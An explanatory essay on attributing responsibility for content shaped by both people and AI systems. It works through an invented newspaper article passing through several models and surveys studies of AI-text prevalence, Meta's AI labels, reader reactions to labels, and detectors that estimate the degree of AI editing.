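# Attributing responsibility when outputs pass through many human and AI hands

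## What is being asked when someone asks who made an output?

Articles, images, computer programs and research papers now often pass through several people and several AI systems before anyone reads or uses them. *Mixed content* is work whose final form at least one person and at least one AI system have shaped. Its *chain* is the ordered series of human and machine steps it goes through before publication or use. To attribute responsibility for mixed content, someone has to work out who did what along the chain and who must answer for the result. Readers may find a *yes-or-no label* on the work, which marks all of it as "AI" or "not AI", but this label doesn't give enough information to attribute responsibility.

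The flood article is an invented example, short enough to follow word by word. A local newspaper publishes it after seven steps:

1. Ana, a reporter, interviews an official about a rising river.
2. A speech model turns the recording into a transcript.
3. Model A, a language model, drafts 600 words from the transcript and Ana's notes.
4. Ana keeps 350 of those words and replaces the other 250 with her own.
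5. Model B, an editing tool, rewords 150 words, 100 of them Ana's and 50 of them Model A's. In the process "up to 40 homes at risk" becomes "40 homes at risk".
6. Ben, an editor, approves the article.
7. Model C writes a 50-word summary, which the newspaper publishes without anyone reading it. It includes the claim that 40 homes were flooded.

Ben approved a text in which 40 homes were at risk, but anyone who reads only the summary will think 40 homes are under water.

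| Words | Who first wrote them | Who reworded them |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Model A | nobody |
| 150 | Ana | nobody |
| 100 | Ana | Model B |
| 50 | Model A | Model B |
| 50 (the summary) | Model C | nobody |

How much of the body counts as AI's work depends on how each word is credited. If a word belongs to whoever worked on it last, machines account for 450 of the 600 words, or 75%. If it belongs to whoever wrote it first, they account for 350, or 58%, because Model B reworked 100 of Ana's words. Both rules are defensible, and a newspaper that wanted a lower number could pick the second.

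Neither rule considers where the facts came from. Ana learned what the official knew about the river by asking, and Model A had only the transcript and her notes to work from. So most of the words are machine-made, but nearly every fact came through Ana, except for the two that Models B and C altered. Marina Adami, writing for the Reuters Institute about journalists who let AI draft their copy, asks whether authorship then lies in doing the reporting or in editing the piece. Ana would be the flood article's author if reporting is what counts, but she would share authorship with Model B and perhaps Ben if editing is.

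### Origin, causal responsibility and accountability

"Who made it?" combines three questions. *Origin* is who or what first produced a given word, image region or idea. *Causal responsibility* is how much difference someone's or something's action made to a result. *Accountability* is the duty to answer for a result, correct it and bear the penalty or cost. Merging the three causes little trouble when one person writes, checks and signs a text alone, but when an output passes through many human and AI hands, each question can have a different answer.

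If the question is about origin, most of the body's wording came from Model A, its information from the official, and the sentence about flooded homes from Model C.

Causal responsibility for that false sentence is harder to assign because it contains two errors. Model C changed "at risk" to "flooded", and Model B had already dropped "up to" from the text that Model C summarised, leaving a bare figure of 40. Without Model B's edit, the summary might have said "up to 40 homes", which would still have been false. Without Model C, no reader would have been told that homes had flooded, but the body of the article would still have overstated the number at risk. A person also decided that summaries would be published without anyone reading them first, and a minute of Ben's time would very likely have stopped this one. Ana played almost no part in the error, unless one counts that there would have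 been no article to summarise without her.

The question may also be about accountability. A resident whose relatives ring in a panic will complain to the newspaper, which, unlike Model C, can print a correction or pay compensation. It is less obvious who inside the newspaper should answer, because Ana's name appears above a sentence she never saw and Ben approved the article before the summary existed. Theories of shared responsibility disagree about such cases.

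Which of these matters depends on who is asking. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dispute over the Caine Prize for African Writing. In October 2026, days after the award, the prize placed its winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial *detector* flagged nearly all of the text. A detector is a program that estimates from the finished work alone whether AI produced or edited it. The story's writer denies using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when the paper was written. A literary prize rewards the person who wrote the words, so its organisers need to know about origin, whereas the resident with the anxious relatives does not much care whether Model A or Ana wrote the third paragraph.

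### What a record of the chain would hold

Answering the three questions properly requires *provenance*, the record of what a work was made from, by which steps, and by whom. *Lineage* is the part of provenance that links a result to the inputs it depends on. The lineage of the "40" in the summary runs back through the text that Model B edited, then the draft, then the transcript, to the recording of the official. Ben's approval is part of the article's provenance, but it isn't part of the number's lineage because it supplied no input to the number.

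In a provenance record, an *agent* is any person, organisation or software that took part in a step. Ana, Ben, the newspaper and all four models are agents in this sense. The term is confusing because "AI agent" usually means a model that acts on its own over several steps, while each of these models performs one task and stops.

*Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026), an overview of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for records of who contributed what, and how much, over time. These records should cover both a single working session and any later generation or remixing of the work. For the flood article, they would include Ana's 250 replacement words, 100 of which no longer appear as she wrote them.

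### How common is mixed content?

People who want to replace the yes-or-no label often assume that most content is now partly machine-processed. This is well supported for recent biomedical papers, and for new code at Google if one accepts the company's own figure. The measured shares are well below half in American newspapers and on the web as a whole. It has not been established for phone photographs.

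Estimates of AI use depend on what each study counts. Some studies look for text or code that AI generated, while others count any sign of AI editing, which gives higher numbers. Studies of finished prose also miss some kinds of machine processing entirely. For example, the transcript in step 2 shaped everything Model A wrote but left no stylistic mark that a detector could find.

The largest count of AI use in newspapers comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran each through the commercial detector Pangram. It classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, about 9.1% in all. "Mixed" is narrower here than in the definition above, and means that some passages look AI-written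 and others look human. Russell and colleagues say they cannot infer from this label what part AI played in a mixed article. At least one author is affiliated with Pangram Labs, so the results call for some care, although a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of a test set of 1,000 articles.

Small papers account for most of the 9.1% total. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at those below. The team checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. One article from the Calexico Chronicle passed as human-written although it contained a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated. Someone had probably supplied the quotation in that form, and the reporter may not have known. Russell and colleagues also cite a survey in which over half of journalists said they used AI to edit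 their work and only about a third said they used it to generate text. AI could therefore have some part in most newsroom work even though a detector flags only one article in eleven. The 9.1% figure covers only detectable AI prose in the summer of 2025.

The figures are far higher for scientific papers. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) studied 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They counted words instead of using AI detectors. An earlier study by the same group had found 379 words, including "delves" and "potential", whose use jumped after chatbots arrived. For each word, Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to its frequency in 2018–2022 and extended that line to estimate how often the word would appear today without AI.

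Call the expected share of papers containing the word *p* and the observed share *q*. If a fraction β of papers had AI help, then

q = (1 − β)p + βr,

where *r* is the share of AI-assisted papers that contain the word. Nobody can observe *r*, but it cannot exceed 1, and putting 1 in its place gives a minimum:

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word shows that at least 25% of abstracts had AI help. Combining many marker words gives a much higher minimum, and Holzwarth and colleagues use the highest stable value as their estimate. For full papers, that estimate was 77% for all of 2025 and 89% for December.

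The 89% covers any AI writing or editing, anywhere in a paper, so a few reworded paragraphs may be enough to count. In random 255-word extracts from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections, so a typical paper with AI help is far from entirely AI-written. The weak point is the straight line used to represent human vocabulary three years after ChatGPT's release. By then, people may have picked up words common in AI writing or learned to avoid them, and Holzwarth and colleagues admit they do not know which effect is stronger. They find some reassurance in surveys, including one from mid-2025 by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance. They also discuss a lower estimate by Kyle Siler, 57% for articles from four publishers in 2025, and argue that his method undercounts.

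In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test and found a much lower figure. They ran 7,251 articles from one journal, *JAMA Network Open*, through the detector Originality.AI and counted an article only if the detector rated more than 10% of it as probably AI-generated. In March 2025, the last month they covered, 11.3% of articles met that threshold. Both results can be right, since Wolfrath and colleagues measured substantial generation in a selective journal, while Holzwarth and colleagues measured any assistance at all, several months later and across a whole field. The higher figure is the relevant one under the broad definition of mixed content, but it can't be assumed to hold for physics or history, which Holzwarth and colleagues did not study.

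Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They corrected for the AI-text detectors' known false positives and false negatives. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 32.8% among English-only pages, 29.5% on .com addresses, and about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses. Since January 2025, the overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would pass half towards the end of 2029.

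Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported only 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. The gap is large given that both studies drew on the same archive and shared a detector. Their 10% is the share of pages the detector flagged, with no adjustment for those it missed. Visokay and colleagues did adjust, added a second detector for English, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Neither figure supports the claim that most pages are written with AI. The corrected figure is probably the better guide to how much AI text is online, though its accuracy depends on how closely the test texts used for the correction resemble real pages.

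To study newly published text, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took monthly samples of English websites from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram. By May 2025, Pangram classified roughly 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues also report 35%, for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. This is weaker corroboration than it seems, because their figure is a share of everything published since late 2022 that was still online in July 2026. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random subset.

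Studies of code mostly try to measure how much of it AI wrote. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to spot AI-generated functions, the small named units of a program, and applied it to 80 million saved changes by 200,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It estimated that AI was writing 30.1% of Python functions from the United States by December 2024. That estimate is nearly two years old, and company figures have risen a lot since. The Decoder, in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, gives Google's own figure as 25% in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the code afterwards. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted bundles of changes a week with no human-written code. Companies have an interest in sounding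 advanced, and none of these figures covers code in general.

The evidence is patchier for public code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) puts the share of GitHub projects with traces of AI coding agents at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. This figure includes projects where an agent contributed to only a few changes, and it misses a lot of use because many tools leave no trace. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories, which store projects' code and its history. They found 850,157 changes by Anthropic's tool Claude Code in the October 2025 data, but a search for the tool's own account name would have found only 28,154 of them. In an earlier snapshot, another tool, Cursor, had left settings files in 28,909 projects but no mark on any individual change. Their totals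 are therefore minimums and can't be converted into a share of all code.

Adami reports that recent Google Pixel phones automatically attach to every picture a signed record that a camera captured it. The record doesn't measure how much AI processing the picture went through. Dolezal and colleagues, who studied only text, call web-scale studies of other media "urgently needed". Anyone measuring the share of photographs with mixed content will first need a rule about the camera's own software. The share could be very high if noise reduction by a trained model counts, but it could be small if only deliberate AI edits do.

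## Where does a yes-or-no AI label go wrong on mixed content?

Any yes-or-no label depends on a rule for reducing a work's whole history to one of two answers. Sensible rules give different answers for the same work, and readers rarely learn which rule a label follows.

### Four rules, applied to the flood article

People who call a work AI-made could reasonably have any of these four rules in mind:

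| Rule | A work counts as AI if | Article body | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI touch | an AI system took part in any step | AI | AI |
| Majority of final words | machines account for more than half of the words | AI | AI |
| Origin of the claims | most of its factual claims began with a machine | not AI | not AI |
| Last substantive hand | a machine was the last to work on its substance | depends on Ben | AI |

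Under the any-touch rule, the body counted as AI from step 2, when the speech model produced a transcript, and nothing Ana or Ben did afterwards could change that. The body also counts as AI under the majority rule, whether measured by last hand (75% machine-made) or, more narrowly, by first writer (58%). If Ana had replaced another 50 of Model A's words, the first-writer share would have dropped to exactly half, and the body would no longer count as AI by that measure. The last-hand share would still be 67%, so by that measure it would.

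The origin rule changes the body's label to "not AI", because what the article reports came from the official, through Ana. Oddly, the summary also counts as "not AI", even though Model C wrote every word and nobody read it. All its claims except the one about flooded homes presumably come from the same interview. If a single machine-made claim were enough to make a text "AI", the summary would count as AI, but so would the body, because Model B changed "up to 40 homes" to "40 homes".

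Under the last-hand rule, the label on the article's body depends on how Ben reviewed it, even though the published article would be identical either way. The body counts as not AI if Ben read it closely and was free to change it, because a person was then the last to work on its substance. If Ben skimmed it and clicked "approve", Model B did the last substantive work, so the body counts as AI.

The any-touch and majority rules agree here only because Model A drafted so much of the text. If Ana had typed all 600 words herself from the machine transcript, without Models A and B, only the any-touch rule would label the body AI. Even when the rules agree, the label doesn't show whether a person reviewed the text. Both rules label the body and the summary "AI", although Ben approved one and nobody read the other.

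A newspaper can also evade the majority rule by swapping synonyms, and the last-hand rule by paying someone to skim the final draft. The any-touch rule is harder to evade without lying, but it would put the label on nearly everything in some fields. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 had AI help, a reader who assumed AI involvement in all of them would be right about nine times in ten without any label.

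### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran into these problems with photographs in 2024. Its label grew out of a case that Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) recounts. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden, edited so that a looped moment suggested inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip did not break the company's policy on manipulated media, because it was edited without AI. In February 2024, the Board recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. Meta began adding labels that May, at first with the words "Made with AI".

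Photographers soon found those words on their own pictures. Meta had revealed little about what set the label off, so a photography news site ran tests, published as PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024). These are some of the results:

| Uploaded to Instagram | "Made with AI" label? |
|---|---|
| Film photo, one dust speck removed with Photoshop's Generative Fill | yes |
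| Photo with a dog replaced by a kitten, using the same tool | yes |
| Photo with a lamppost removed by Lightroom's Generative Remove | no |
| Photo edited with Photoshop's AI-powered Sky Replacement | no |
| Image generated by DALL-E | yes |
| Image generated by Stable Diffusion | no |
| Image from Meta's own generator | yes |
| Screenshot of an image from Meta's generator | no |

The tester could have removed the dust speck just as well with Photoshop's older Spot Healing Brush, which did not set off the label.

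None of the four rules produces this pattern. Meta's systems looked for signals that software had left in the file, according to the account of the launch in *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale* (Hilbert, Greene and colleagues, 2025). They did not measure how much of a picture AI had made. Some signals were metadata, information stored alongside the picture, in the formats of two industry standards, C2PA and IPTC. Others were invisible watermarks, hidden patterns that a generator places in its output. In effect, a photo counted as AI if it still carried a signal left by an AI tool. Edits made with Generative Remove went unlabelled because it was an early-access feature and Adobe, which makes Photoshop and Lightroom, was not yet attaching the metadata. Adobe told PetaPixel that it would do so on general release, so the same edit to the same photo could get a different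 label after a software update.

Meta acknowledges in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study it submitted to Partnership on AI, that labels on minor edits surprised many creators. In July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info", explaining that the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The new label is harder to call false because it is less specific. A photographer who used AI to remove a speck can hardly dispute it, but a viewer can't tell from it whether AI removed a speck or generated the whole scene.

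That September, Meta moved the label for posts that AI had only edited from the post itself into a menu. This helped photographers, but *Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content* (2024) pointed out a new problem at the time. A real photograph that someone has altered with AI to mislead people also counts as "only edited", and viewers may now be less likely to notice the alteration.

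Hilbert and colleagues call the underlying difficulty "materiality", meaning whether an edit changes anything that matters. The visual-technology site Kaptur quotes their warning that "even minor edits can significantly affect the content's meaning". In the flood article, Model B dropped "up to", just two words out of 600, and made the article overstate the danger. A threshold based on edit size would have missed that change and flagged a harmless rewrite of three paragraphs.

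Meta has kept adjusting its labelling. Earlier in 2026, it required labels on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not on still images, though its systems might label those anyway. In September, the complaints of 2024 came back. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, described "AI Content" labels on photos after minor edits in the design program Canva, such as removing the background, while AI-generated images went unlabelled. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) reported the same two failures. The cause was unclear. It also isn't clear that all of these labels were mistakes. gen-ai.news calls background removal a long-standing, non-generative technique, but Kaptur argues that a designer who does it in Adobe's Firefly has technically generated content with AI.

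The current rules date from 2 December 2026. Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a label on Instagram and Facebook, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Posts that lack a required label lose reach, and Meta will stop recommending repeat offenders to new audiences. Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images are exempt. Creators can ask for a review, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes Instagram's admission that its systems "may not always get this right". Detection errors, which used to embarrass photographers, can now also reduce their audience.

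Ads have a different threshold. Social Media Today reported in July 2026 that Meta labels ads when advertisers use its own AI features to "create or significantly edit" an image or video. Meta also labels an ad when it detects that outside AI tools created or edited it, and the reported wording doesn't require those edits to be significant.

Meta's new rule suits deepfakes much better than the old one did, but it wouldn't help the readers of the flood article. Suppose the newspaper posts a video in which a realistic synthetic voice reads Ana's accurate paragraphs over footage of the river. The video would probably need a label, since Meta's earlier guidance already required one for realistic AI voiceovers. If the newspaper instead posts a genuine photo of the river with Model C's false sentence in the caption, the rule as reported wouldn't require a label.

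### What readers infer from a label

The photographers complained that viewers would take "Made with AI" to mean "fake". Experiments with text suggest that they were right to worry. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels on images, describes earlier work by Altay and Gilardi in which labels reduced trust in news headlines, even when the headlines were true or human-made, because participants believed that AI had written the whole text. A reader who saw "AI" above the flood article might well conclude that nobody had been interviewed for it.

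Some earlier experiments found that an AI label lowered perceived accuracy or quality, while others found no significant change. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that part of this disagreement comes from using samples of volunteers, who may react differently from one study to the next. Its experiment instead used a high-quality probability sample of British adults, who were invited at random. Half of the participants saw a text with an "AI-generated" label, and half saw the same text without it. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. Since only the label differed, the text itself can't explain the lower rating. If a text is accurate, any such drop makes readers' judgement worse.

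A label's effect also depends on what readers expect of the surrounding material. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants read identical human-written Airbnb profiles, presented as either AI-written or human-written. Presenting the profiles as AI-written lowered trust only among participants who believed they were seeing a mixture of both kinds. This is a problem for labels on social media, because feeds contain both.

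A small change in a label's wording can make it read as an accusation. Epstein and colleagues, whose work *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also reviews, found that people correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and plain "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Another team compared ten label designs and found that all ten made participants believe AI had generated or edited the content, although trust in the label itself varied with the design. Meta's change of wording therefore mattered. If readers do distrust articles labelled as AI because they imagine full automation, "edited with AI" should reduce trust in an accurate article less than "AI-generated" would, though readers still wouldn't know what AI had edited.

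Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled items. When only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the rest more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The finding comes from warnings about disputed content, so it applies to AI labels only by analogy, though a close one.

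Platforms do miss a lot. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five had promised to label synthetic content, and the results were inconsistent and often underwhelming. To see how much a missing label is worth, let *a* be the share of AI images in a feed and *s* the share of those that the platform labels, and assume that it never labels a real photo by mistake. The share of AI images among the unlabelled ones is then

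a(1 − s) / (1 − as).

If 30% of the images are AI-made and the platform catches half of them, about 18% of the unlabelled images are AI-made (0.15 / 0.85). A missing label therefore makes an image less likely to be AI-made, but a viewer who treats every unlabelled image as authentic will be wrong more than one time in six.

In many of these experiments, every item has the same real source, usually human, so they can measure the effect of a label but not what happens when a label contradicts the item it is attached to. Some image studies have the opposite gap. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reviews one that used only misleading AI images, so that study couldn't show what labels do to harmless ones. Neither design tests photographs with mistaken labels, which caused Meta so much trouble.

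### Do readers use more detail when they get it?

In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, reviewed in *Content Authenticities* (Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues, 2025), letting participants see the sequence of changes that a piece of media had gone through improved both trust and accuracy. Moruzzi and colleagues also held a workshop with 34 people from fields such as media, design and creative-industry research, and concluded that users need richer and more nuanced information as provenance data becomes common. The workshop is weaker evidence about the public because the organisers recruited people who were already interested in provenance, who are the most likely to want more of it.

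Outside a study, hardly anyone opens the detail. Meta published counts for 1 to 29 October 2024, when "AI info" was in place and users could tap it to learn more:

| Platform | Times the label appeared | Taps and similar actions | Appearances per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | about 15,000 |
| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | about 17,000 |
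| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | about 310 |

The ratios exaggerate people's indifference, because Meta counted a view whenever the label appeared on a screen, whether or not anyone noticed it, and someone who has already learned what "AI info" means has little reason to tap it again. Still, if the important facts appear only after a tap, almost everyone will see only the label itself. More detailed information seems to help people who look at it, so the practical difficulty is fitting it into the few words they will read without tapping.

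### When a simple label is enough

Moruzzi and colleagues explain the appeal of simple labels with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, reflective thinking. Someone scrolling through a feed is thinking fast and can take in a plain warning with little effort. An editor deciding whether to publish a picture is thinking slowly and can use its full history. Studies in their review found that yes-or-no warnings about misinformation reduced trust in misleading items but also made people more suspicious of factual material. Other studies found that AI labels had this second effect too. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how much of the labelled material is misleading.

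A yes-or-no label works fairly well for wholly synthetic, realistic media. For example, someone might generate a video of a collapsing bridge from a one-line prompt and post it unchanged. AI took part, machines made every frame, and no person worked on the video afterwards. Only the origin rule causes trouble, because the claim that a bridge collapsed began with whoever typed the prompt. But viewers mainly need to know that no camera recorded the event, and a platform can tell them so without measuring anyone's contribution. Adobe took a similar position in its statement to PetaPixel, saying that platforms should call an image AI-made only if it is wholly AI-generated, and should let viewers see the full editing history of anything else.

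Meta's research supports this narrower use. In a passage Kaptur quotes, Hilbert and colleagues say that people care less about whether AI created or altered something than whether it is "real". The question "Did this happen in front of a camera?" often has a yes-or-no answer, even for mixed content. The answer is yes for the beach with its dust speck removed and no for the kitten that replaced the dog. But an AI label is only a rough guide to that answer. The looped Biden clip was misleading without any use of AI, so an AI label would not have applied to it.

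Omitting the label can also skew credit, because people guess who made the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit unlabeled artworks they like to humans, whatever the real source. The study can't show whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it or the other way round. Either way, an accurate label would correct people who mistake an AI picture for human work.

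### Would a graded scale do better?

The obvious fix is a label with more than two values. Meta already distinguishes posts that AI created from posts that AI modified. One proposal for writing has five levels. At level 1, the writer uses no AI. At level 2, AI handles mechanical jobs such as grammar, and at level 3 it supplies ideas or drafts that the writer substantially reworks. At level 4, AI writes most of the prose and a person edits it, and at level 5 it produces the whole text from a short prompt. With such a scale, a university could allow level 2 and forbid level 4, and a blogger could disclose level 3 without seeming to admit wrongdoing.

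In the flood article, the summary is clearly at level 5 and the body is somewhere below it. The scale therefore improves on the any-touch and majority rules, which label both texts "AI". The body's exact level is harder to decide because Ana replaced 250 of Model A's 600 words, which could be the substantial reworking of level 3 or the editing of level 4. People who disagreed over "AI" or "not AI" can still disagree over 3 or 4. If the newspaper wants a single number for the whole page, it also has to decide whether 50 bad words at level 5 outweigh 600 better ones.

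The deeper problem, which adding levels can't fix, is that a scale ranks all works in one order, from less AI to more, but the four rules measure different things. Compare the flood article's body with an essay that someone types without help, using "facts" that a chatbot invented. The flood article is more AI if we count words, but the essay is more AI if we count claims. One scale can't reflect both rankings, so its designer still has to choose what to measure, just as with the four rules. The five-level scale mostly measures who wrote the prose, and would probably put the essay at level 3, no higher than the flood article, even though a chatbot invented the essay's facts.

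The scale also doesn't record whether anyone has checked the output. A level 5 summary that an expert has reviewed line by line gets the same number as one that nobody has opened.

PetaPixel suggests that platforms label only photographs that nobody has edited. This would spare photographers the stigma of an AI label, but someone would have to define "unedited". Kaptur points out that phones now fuse several exposures, and sometimes swap in a better facial expression, without any command from the user. Positive labels also misled some users in a study by Sherman and colleagues, which Moruzzi and colleagues review. These users read too much into signs of confirmation and came to trust potential misinformation.

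Short answers to separate questions would serve readers better than a finer scale. The newspaper could print: "Reported by Ana. Drafted partly by AI and approved by an editor. Summary written by AI and not checked." This tells readers where the facts came from, what AI wrote and who checked it, so they can trust the body more than the summary. The label is too long for a busy feed or for an icon like those the European Union has tested on users, and it is reliable only if the newspaper knows who did what and reports it honestly. Editors would not want to print that a summary was unchecked, and the easiest way to avoid that is to have someone read it.

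## Can human and AI parts be told apart in the finished work?

A newspaper can print who did what only if somebody kept a record. Otherwise, the finished text is the only evidence. Detectors distinguish purely human from purely machine text fairly well under favourable conditions, and some now estimate how much of a text AI edited, and where. In the flood article, it matters most where the facts came from and which edit made them false, and detectors are much worse at identifying either.

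### What a detector has to go on

Many detectors rely on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a sequence of words is according to a language model. Machine prose tends to have lower perplexity because models favour probable words. Other detectors are classifiers that learn patterns from texts developers have labelled "human" or "AI". Both kinds infer how a text was produced from how closely it resembles human or machine writing.

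AI editing leaves different traces from AI writing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 5,000 human texts, 40,000 AI-generated texts and 273,000 AI-edited texts on 14 simple features of style. The generated texts had a much more varied vocabulary than the human texts and more even word use. With these features alone, a simple classifier told human from generated text with 92% accuracy. Editing barely changed the variety of vocabulary and made word use slightly less even. It mainly lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words like "the" and "of". A detector trained on wholly generated text may therefore rely on the wrong signs when applied to AI-edited text.

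### From a verdict to a degree

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how detectors respond to different amounts of editing. They took 300 human texts from before the widespread use of chatbots and had five language models polish them, with instructions ranging from "extremely minor" to "major" changes. After discarding versions that had drifted too far in meaning, they had about 14,700 polished texts, a collection they call APT-Eval. They ran 12 detectors on it. These are some of the shares flagged as AI:

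| Detector | Less AI editing | More AI editing |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 47.69% (minor polish) | 51.98% (major polish) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 10.07% (1% of words) | 9.59% (75% of words) |
| GLTR | 6.83% (none) | 40.87% (extremely minor polish) |

Under the any-touch rule, a detector should flag every polished text. Under the majority rule, it should flag few lightly polished texts and many heavily polished ones. RoBERTa-large's results fit neither pattern, since it flagged about half of each group.

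Commercial detectors also flagged texts that AI had only slightly edited. After the lightest polish by Llama 2, the oldest of the five models, GPTZero flagged 65% of texts and Pangram 43%. The detectors generally flagged fewer texts polished by newer models. Still, some of the newspaper articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated in the survey by Russell and colleagues may have been written by people who then used an AI tool for light final edits.

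Saha and Feizi called for labels that reflect degrees of AI involvement. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that scores the extent of AI editing in a text from 0 to 1. They paired human-written texts with AI-edited versions and used similarity measures to calculate how much the editing had changed each text. They checked these measures against human judgements. Then they trained a model to predict the amount of editing from the edited version alone, so that it could score a text without the original.

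Thai and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.4% for sorting texts into human, AI and mixed. F1 combines how many members of a class a detector finds with how often it is right when it assigns a text to that class. In a separate test by Shan and colleagues, the larger version of EditLens reached an AUROC of 0.97 for human against AI-edited text, meaning that in a random pair with one text of each kind, the edited one gets the higher score 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For edited against fully generated text, the AUROC was only 0.85, so EditLens is better at detecting that AI was involved than at distinguishing AI editing from AI writing. The simple style features showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.80 on the first task and 0.98 on the second.

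### Which words did AI change?

A single score for a whole text doesn't show where the editing is. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, score each word instead. To produce training examples, their program lines up a human original with its AI-edited version in two stages. It first finds stretches of identical words and uses them as anchors. Between the anchors, it pairs words that have similar meanings in context, without letting the pairs cross. Each word in the edited version then falls into one of three groups:

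| Word in the edited text | Edited? (*q*) | Intensity (*μ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the original | 0 | none |
| Substituted for another word | 1 | 1 minus the similarity of the two words |
| Inserted, with no counterpart | 1 | 1 |

Three numbers summarise the text. The scope *Q* is the share of words that AI edited, the intensity *M* is the average *μ* of those edited words, and the overall magnitude is

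S = Q × M.

After training, MixDetect needs only the finished text. It estimates *q* and *μ* for every word and calculates the three totals from them.

Very different edits can have the same magnitude. Suppose an AI tool edits two 600-word articles, polishing one lightly throughout and rewriting a single section of the other:

| | Edited words | Q | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light polish throughout | 480 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
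| One section heavily rewritten | 120 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

A detector that reported only *S* would give the two articles the same result, but an editor with ten minutes to check the second one would want to know which 120 words to read.

In tests, MixDetect identified edited words with an AUROC of 0.885. Its estimates of scope had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the true values (1 would mean a perfect match in order). The correlation for intensity was lower, at 0.640 for whole texts and 0.384 for individual substituted words. MixDetect can therefore help show where AI may have edited a text, but it is a poor measure of how much AI changed a particular word. A version also trained on wholly AI-generated text sorted human, edited and generated texts with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three classes) of 0.916. EditLens scored 0.881 on the same test.

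MixDetect distinguishes ordinary revision from AI editing. In 86 sets of essay drafts, the average *S* stayed at about 0.011 after people revised their own work, while AI-edited versions averaged 0.594. It is less dependable when a person edits an AI draft, as Ana did. Such editing should lower *S*, and it did in 96.8% of cases in a collection edited by professional writers, but in only 66.5% in another edited by human experts.

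Even a perfect version of MixDetect would not settle how much of the flood article is AI's work. It would give 1 to each of the 350 surviving words that Model A wrote and 0 to each of the 150 words of Ana's that no model changed. Her other 100 words, which Model B reworded, would score in between. *S* would fall between the 58% and 75% from the first section, depending on how heavily Model B reworded those 100 words.

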